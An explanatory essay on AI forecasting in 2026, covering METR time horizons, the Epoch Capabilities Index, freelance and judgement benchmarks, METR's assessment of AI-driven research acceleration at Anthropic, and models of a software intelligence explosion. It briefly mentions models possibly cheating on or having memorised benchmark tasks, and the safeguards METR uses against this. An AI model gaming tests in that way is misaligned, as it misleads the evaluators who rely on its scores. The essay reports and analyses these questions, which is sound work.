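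Nardo thinks this will matter more as politics and economics increasingly determine how AI develops, because nobody can predict them by extending a line on a graph. Kokotajlo's good technical record gives some support to the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no deliberate slowdown. It gives much less support to a forecast of what will actually happen in 2027, because he and several heads of AI companies are now calling for a slowdown, which may happen.

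### What a good record on tests is worth

Epoch AI compared the volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group forecast higher test scores for 2025, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose 2025 forecasts for AGI were decades apart, differed mainly over how much test scores reveal about progress towards it. If both expect AI to score 80% on a programming test next year and it does, the result is no reason to prefer one AGI date to the other. A forecaster with a poor record of predicting test scores has probably misunderstood the technology, but a good record shows only that the forecaster understands the trend, not whether the trend leads to AI that is better than people at everything.

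The researchers who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 probably expected this to happen around the time AI overtook people in general, or later. AI solved one in 2026, when it was still unreliable at ordinary jobs such as editing a video. Either AI is much closer to general superiority than the researchers believed, or solving famous problems requires less general ability than they believed. The first explanation would justify moving the old survey dates for human-level AI many years earlier, while the second would suggest that the error was mainly about mathematics. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both, so it is reasonable to expect human-level AI earlier than the survey dates, but not 28 years earlier.

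Revenue is a better clue to AI's general usefulness than any test, because customers pay for work they can use. Dwarkesh Patel had observed that AI was becoming more impressive as fast as people with early forecasts predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with late forecasts predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except possibly for revenue, which grew faster than either group expected. Still, customers will pay a great deal for a tool that does part of a job, and revenue of $100 billion a year is small compared with what the world spends on human labour.

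The most useful finding in the record may be that forecasters from several different groups underestimated AI's progress on most of the things they could measure, in both 2022 and 2025. Anyone who relies on LEAP's 2050 estimate needs a reason to think that the panel, which underestimated progress over a few months, is not also underestimating it over decades. One possible reason is that the last abilities AI lacks will be the hardest to build. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in the machine-learning research test are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. It recommends collecting more data on what AI does outside tests, where forecasters had the least evidence.

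## Whether test results show human-level thinking

Forecasters who use trends in test scores to predict when AI will surpass human thinking have to assume that the scores rise in step with general ability. Most of these forecasts use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both have risen faster in 2026 than their long-run trends. Results on messier work are less consistent. In about a year, the share of real freelance projects that the best AI completes to a professional's standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, but on a test of research judgement the newest models do no better than chance.

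### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how long its tasks take people by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It asks them to work as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. In one task described by the newsletter Understanding AI, a programmer takes about eight hours to rewrite a tool for trade executions so that it runs on graphics chips without losing any of its functions.

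Each AI then tries every task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. In the notation of METR (2026), the curve comes to:

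chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. If t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ 2, whatever β is. For an 80% chance, (t ÷ h)^β has to equal 1/4, so:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimated h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A β of 0.6 roughly fits that model's results and gives these chances:

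| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 4% |

An AI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the longest task it can do at a 50% success rate is ten times as long as the longest it can do at 80%. An AI that "can do 12-hour tasks" at the 50% rate therefore fails one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

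The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always passed about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also excludes long jobs that are really many short ones, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

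### How fast the horizon grows

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Then METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the recent trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
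|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of this change came from using new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

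The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

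METR's existing tasks could not measure much beyond that, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

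### From a task length to a date

In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's requirement since April for an AI that could replace a company's programmers has been a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. To reach that, the horizon would have to double about 9.4 times (log₂(2,000 ÷ 3)). This would take about 38 months if each doubling takes four months and 66 months if each takes seven.

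Other requirements and doubling times give very different dates from the same measurement:

| 80% horizon required | Every doubling takes 7 months | Every doubling takes 4 months | The first takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work (167 hours) | September 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | October 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | October 2032 | January 2030 | August 2028 |
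| 10 years (20,000 hours) | October 2033 | August 2030 | October 2028 |

The dates span six years. If doublings keep getting shorter, requiring ten years of work instead of one delays the date by only about four months. If they stay at seven months, it delays the date by two years. The choice of success rate matters too. A 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would need 5.6 doublings to reach a working year, which would take until autumn 2028 at four months each. But few companies would give an AI a year-long project with only a 50% chance of success.

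Only one cell in the table falls in 2027, the one that combines the easiest requirement with the fastest growth. Forecasters who expect automated coding in 2027 therefore need other evidence, such as the productivity gains that programmers report.

### How exact the figures are

The statistical uncertainty in a single model's time horizon can exceed a year of progress. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. METR's revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the times for the rest, and it calculates that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

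The fitted curve behaves oddly when an AI nears the end of the task set. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The horizon fell because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks.

Errors like these affect dates less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by about five months. An error that grows with task length would shift them more, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out.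 For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than the measured growth.

The statistician William Fithian questions whether all doublings are equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid progress measured in those years was probably an artefact of the tasks. That can't explain the growth since then, because Fithian found that difficulty outside this stretch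 was close to what METR assumes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure. It combines benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, much as examiners compare students who took different exams. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the numbers that best fit all the known scores. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high number even if it was never tested on the easy ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

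Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to do this gained 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and at 14 points a year the record would have reached about 168 by November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about five months ahead of that pace, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. The 6-point gap is more than noise, since the 90% interval around Fable 5's score was about 3 points either way.

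No score on this index corresponds to a person, so a record score can't show that AI has reached human level. A point also has no fixed meaning outside the scale, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 might be a small or a large share of the distance to the best human experts.

The index also depends on benchmarks that still separate good models from better ones, and these are running out. FrontierMath's hardest tier contains research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier as recently as early 2026 and that Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 98% on the same tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people find easy, which leaves very little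 room for better models to score higher on either test.

### Clean tasks and paid projects

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR acknowledges this and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It found that time horizons grow at similar exponential rates in other fields but from very different starting points, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

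In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced a more direct test of paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Its score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

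The best AI scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* by Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This sixteenfold rise in about a year is the best evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a computer can mark, because people judge these projects by eye.

The scores are still lower than the time horizons would suggest. Half of the projects took the freelancer less than about 12 hours. If they were like METR's tasks, an AI with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of them, but GPT-6 Astra completes about a fifth. This is partly because work such as animation requires skills that METR's software tasks don't test, and partly because matching a professional is a stricter standard.

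Even these projects are more clearly defined than a job. The client has already decided what to make and written it down, and the project ends with a file that someone can inspect. An employee also has to notice when the brief is wrong, persuade a colleague or drop a plan that isn't working. A score of 100% would mean that AI could replace freelancers on commissions of this kind, which would be a huge change, but those other abilities would still be untested.

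### Tests of judgement

A superhuman AI researcher needs research taste, and Baig, Joren and Benton tested part of this in *TASTE* (2026). They asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* by Sarah Wang reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower.

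With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The original best score was at the edge of what luck could produce, and a score slightly below half doesn't show that a model has worse judgement than its predecessors. But 77% is far outside that range, so a model as good as the experts would almost certainly have stood out. None did, although these are among the models that set records on the Epoch index.

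A sceptic can object that the labels are opinions. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which were worth the effort, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right. Judging someone else's proposal on paper also differs from running experiments and changing plans when they fail. And the proposals concern safety, while the forecasts depend on research that makes AI more capable. TASTE is good evidence that AI does not yet share human experts' judgement on one kind of question, but weaker evidence about how well AI would direct its own research programme.

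METR's November update also included judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

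Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the gap. A model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so this method works best on tasks where a computer can mark the attempts quickly. Scores have also tended to rise fastest on the benchmarks that most resemble the training.

To guard against the cruder problem of models cheating or having already seen the answers, METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and has people review suspicious runs. When it left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public problems about optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. These precautions can't remove the general resemblance between training and test tasks, which exists even when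 no model cheats.

### Work inside the AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well AI does the work their own staff give it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with the horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch index. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's.

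Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well would finish sooner. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer an hour might take METR's contractors most of a day, so the same AI would have a much shorter horizon if it were measured by the engineer's time. If the ratio stayed fixed, a factor of 33 would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months, because it is about five doublings at four months each.

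Naam's other finding, which is harder to answer, is that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly than the predicted horizon between June and October 2026, so the ratio was increasing. If that continues, the doubling time on METR's tasks is too short for real work, and every date in the table above is too early. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have given AI harder jobs as it improved, which would hide some of its progress.

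METR says an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do a professional's 8-hour day of work, because the professional has knowledge of the project that METR's contractors lack. If horizons keep growing at the current pace, the exact horizon needed to replace programmers matters little, since even a tenfold disagreement about it shifts the date by only 13 months. But Lifland and colleagues leave open the possibility that no finite horizon is enough, however fast horizons grow, because the work also requires something that longer tasks of the same kind don't measure.

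### The result that would decide it

A decisive test would use long, open-ended projects that no company could have trained for. Suppose an AI company chose 50 research projects, each expected to take a team several months, and randomly assigned them to AI working alone or to good human researchers with the same computing power. Both groups would choose their own experiments. Outside experts would judge the results without knowing who produced them, and a year later the company would check which findings it had used. If AI did as well as the researchers, it would be very hard to argue that test scores reflect only skill at well-defined tasks. If AI had a horizon of several months on METR's tasks but still clearly lost to the researchers, the scores would no longer track the ability that the forecasts depend on.

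Nobody has run such an experiment, but evidence that is easier to gather could come in 2027. A model that agreed with the experts on 71 of the 92 pairs in TASTE would match the human estimate, and testing it on a larger set of new pairs would show whether that score was due to chance. OpenAI could also report whether the horizon on a fixed sample of its staff's work doubles every four months, as METR's does. If a model matched the human estimate and OpenAI's horizon grew that fast, the early forecasters would have much stronger reason to treat the trend as a guide to general ability. Another year of records on the Epoch index, with TASTE scores still near 50%, would support the view that AI is pulling ahead mainly where its answers are easy to check.

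## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Superhuman AI in 2027 would require faster progress than AI companies were making before late 2025, and the forecasters who expect it think most of the speedup will come from AI itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, copied short snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then had agents edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible future stage that Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train new models on their own. Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps with research at the leading companies, but people disagree about how much it speeds up progress and whether the gains will compound.

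### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

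METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. For the first question, it compared how quickly scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day most of the company's employees could use it.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
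|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9x means that Anthropic progressed almost as much in one year as it previously did in two. The confidence interval makes this figure look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the spread of difficulty among test tasks. Other assumptions about difficulty gave results from 1.1x, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9x, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

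The figure of 1.4x for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are less reliable.

Scores from unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x, from the 1.7x that Anthropic had published earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the underlying rate was unchanged. A sceptic could still argue this from the public models alone.

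METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

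Redaction could make the public case look weaker or stronger than the full one. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger, since METR was confident enough to publish a conclusion that the public evidence supports only loosely. But METR's staff did not all agree, and they wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

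### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, though this leaves open Tadepalli's question about the computing power used for experiments. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

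Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several measures of AI capability, which seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024. Those models came from a change in how companies trained AI. A similar discovery in late 2025 could have sped up Anthropic's progress for a year or more, and outsiders would have trouble telling its effects apart from those of AI's help. METR may have had the evidence to separate the two but could not publish it.

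In the interviews, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that they now test far more ideas. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

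METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this finding significant despite the weak evidence. It matters more for the forecasts than the exact current pace does, because a steady doubling would bring every milestone closer even without a runaway process. It is also among the hardest findings for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

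### Anthropic's account of its own progress

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR was able to compare this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

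The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra, reaching it requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. A central estimate just below 2, which might itself be too high, is consistent with being below the threshold. But the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gives readers little idea of how close the company thought it was.

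In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was small and asked questions that people find hard to answer accurately.

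In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment four days earlier that Anthropic had already met the threshold. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, so both Anthropic and Cotra could be right. Anthropic's statement confirms that the company expects AI to double its pace, but it is not a second measurement showing that AI has already done so.

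### How much faster AI makes programmers

Until 2026, the best-known experiment on this question found that AI slowed programmers down. From February to June 2025, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks they needed to do on their own open-source projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

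METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that returning programmers now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results don't clearly show that AI saved either group time.

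By then, many programmers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers worked on other things while an agent was busy, which made their hours hard to count. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI speeds up work.

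The 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed, because both the tools and the way people use them have changed. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still relevant, since much of the later evidence is self-reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned whether Anthropic's staff surveys captured more than a general impression, and suggested that an outside party survey or interview the staff instead. In October 2026, Anthropic employees voting by emoji in informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

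### Why faster workers do not mean equally fast progress

Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, eight of them spent coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other two hours remain. The whole job then takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast, not counting any wait for computing power. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would be only five times as fast. If coding were half the work, the most AI could do by speeding it up would be to make the job twice as fast.

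This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, when coding becomes cheap they do more of it, like the Anthropic researcher who described trying ideas that people used to skip. Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, estimated the effect from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the simplest version:

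researcher uplift = (increase in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. Kwa found that this answer barely changed under different assumptions about how easily extra code could make up for other work, except for the assumption in the ten-hour example that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. With half of the time spent coding, that assumption would limit the increase in useful code to twofold, but Anthropic reported an eightfold increase.

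But much of that code may not be useful. AI tends to write longer programs than people do, and researchers now produce extras they would never have written by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who had AI build a tool to visualise how a project's tasks depended on one another. Correcting for longer programs alone could bring the uplift down to about 2x. Kwa's central estimate for help from coding agents was around 2.5x, but others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

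The need for computing power reduces the gain further. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. The table holds computing power to its usual growth and assumes, as Cotra does in her example, that better methods normally account for half of AI progress:

| Researcher uplift | Speed at which researchers find better methods | Overall pace of progress |
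|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (Kwa's estimate for spring 2026) | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 3.5x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 7.4x | 3x | 2x |
| 12x (Anthropic's October polls) | 3.9x | 2.5x |

Unlike the table, Cotra's figure of about 10x for a doubled pace also allows for easy ideas running out. She notes that this is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. The match gives METR's estimate some support, but the polls are a weak check because the 2025 trial found that people could be wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

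Kwa's figure is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate. A 2.5x uplift in the spring would have raised the overall pace by only about a third, so AI's help would have had to grow very quickly to account for most of a doubling by October. That is possible, since code merged per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in about two quarters, and Kwa counted only help with coding. But Kwa's figure is also consistent with AI having caused less than 80% of the acceleration.

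### When progress would accelerate by itself

AI could double the pace of progress without causing it to keep rising. The pace will keep rising only if AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Model already includes this condition. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to meet it once AI can do all the research.

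Tom Davidson and others express the condition as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI a company gets from the same chips. When AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on those chips. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1.

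In the simplest model, where twice as many researchers do twice as much work, the time for each doubling equals the time for the one before multiplied by 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Just over 3 years |
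| 1.4 | 18% shorter | About 2 years and 5 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 15 months |

The best historical data, from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, gave an r of about 1.4. In a 2025 follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20%.

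The central estimate is above 1, but the range extends well to either side of 1, so these figures don't show whether progress would accelerate by itself. They could be too low, because better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. They could also be too high, because companies were adding computing power along with researchers in the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from the chips. Ege Erdil doubts that a software-only singularity will happen, partly because this evidence is thin.

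METR's estimate does not measure r. In October 2026, AI was still helping people do research, and that help can speed up progress whether r is 0.8 or 1.4. Better evidence would come from a company that had automated its research and recorded whether each efficiency gain came faster or slower than the last on the same number of chips.

### Whether computing power is the limit

Many researchers think a shortage of chips, rather than of people, limits AI research. A technique that improves a small model often fails on a large one, so a company has to test it at large scale, where a single bad choice can ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars. Even a million AI systems doing research would have to wait for those runs to finish.

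How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, which Greenblatt's formula assumes, adding labour can speed up research without limit, although each addition helps less. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs keep the same weights, even unlimited labour makes research only 2.2 times as fast. At 0.8, the limit is about 24 times. A fairly small difference in the elasticity can therefore determine whether an intelligence explosion is possible on today's chips.

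Davidson replies that better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop the failing ones early and learn more from small models. More efficient software would also let a company run more experiments with models of a given ability. Finally, companies have been running fewer experiments close to the size of their largest models, because those models have grown so quickly, yet progress has not slowed. This last reply is the strongest because it is based on something that has already happened. The reply about efficiency is weaker if only the largest experiments give reliable answers, because better software doesn't let a company run more of those on the same chips.

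Economists have tried to measure directly how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could easily replace computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments, they found signs in the same data that each was of little use without the other.

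If METR's estimate is right, it is evidence against the tightest limit. Lifland and colleagues derive an AI-driven pace of 1.7x from it. That pace requires companies to find better methods about 2.4 times as fast, which is more than an elasticity of 0.5 would allow. This argument fails if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments than usual, or if the true acceleration is near the low end of METR's range. Even if the argument holds, research could still reach a limit at five or ten times the old speed.

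Companies are also adding chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which multiplies total research input by about 1.6 a year in Greenblatt's formula. This growth eases the bottleneck, but AI progress has long depended on it to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It would help sustain a faster pace, but a sudden jump would have to come mostly from labour.

The outside world may limit other kinds of AI progress. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that developers have to test systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents in real conditions and wait for them to fail. The need for real-world testing constrains AI research much less, since companies can run most of its experiments on their own computers. But it could still delay the step from AI that is superhuman at research to AI that is better than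 experts at everything.

### The chance of a deliberate delay

People could also choose to slow the process down. Dario Amodei called on the industry to do so in September 2026, while METR was working inside Anthropic. Clark reports that about 1,337 people at the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for any slowdown beyond what companies had already been doing.

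A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, December 2026). Some forecasters thought existing safety measures might already have caused a one-month delay.

The forecasters thought a long delay would probably require government action. One or two companies can slow down voluntarily, but getting every company near the frontier to agree is much harder and might take a disaster caused by AI. Federal rules would be more effective than state ones, but they would need the support of either the president or two-thirds of both houses of Congress. The forecasters disagreed most about China. Some expected Chinese companies to catch up quickly if the US slowed down alone, while others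 saw a better chance of an agreement. As a result, their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%.

Oscar combined the panel's forecast with the AI Futures Project's November dates, which made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The median delay was about four months, but a few very long delays raised the average to about eight. This adjustment would move a median of late 2027 to the middle of 2028.

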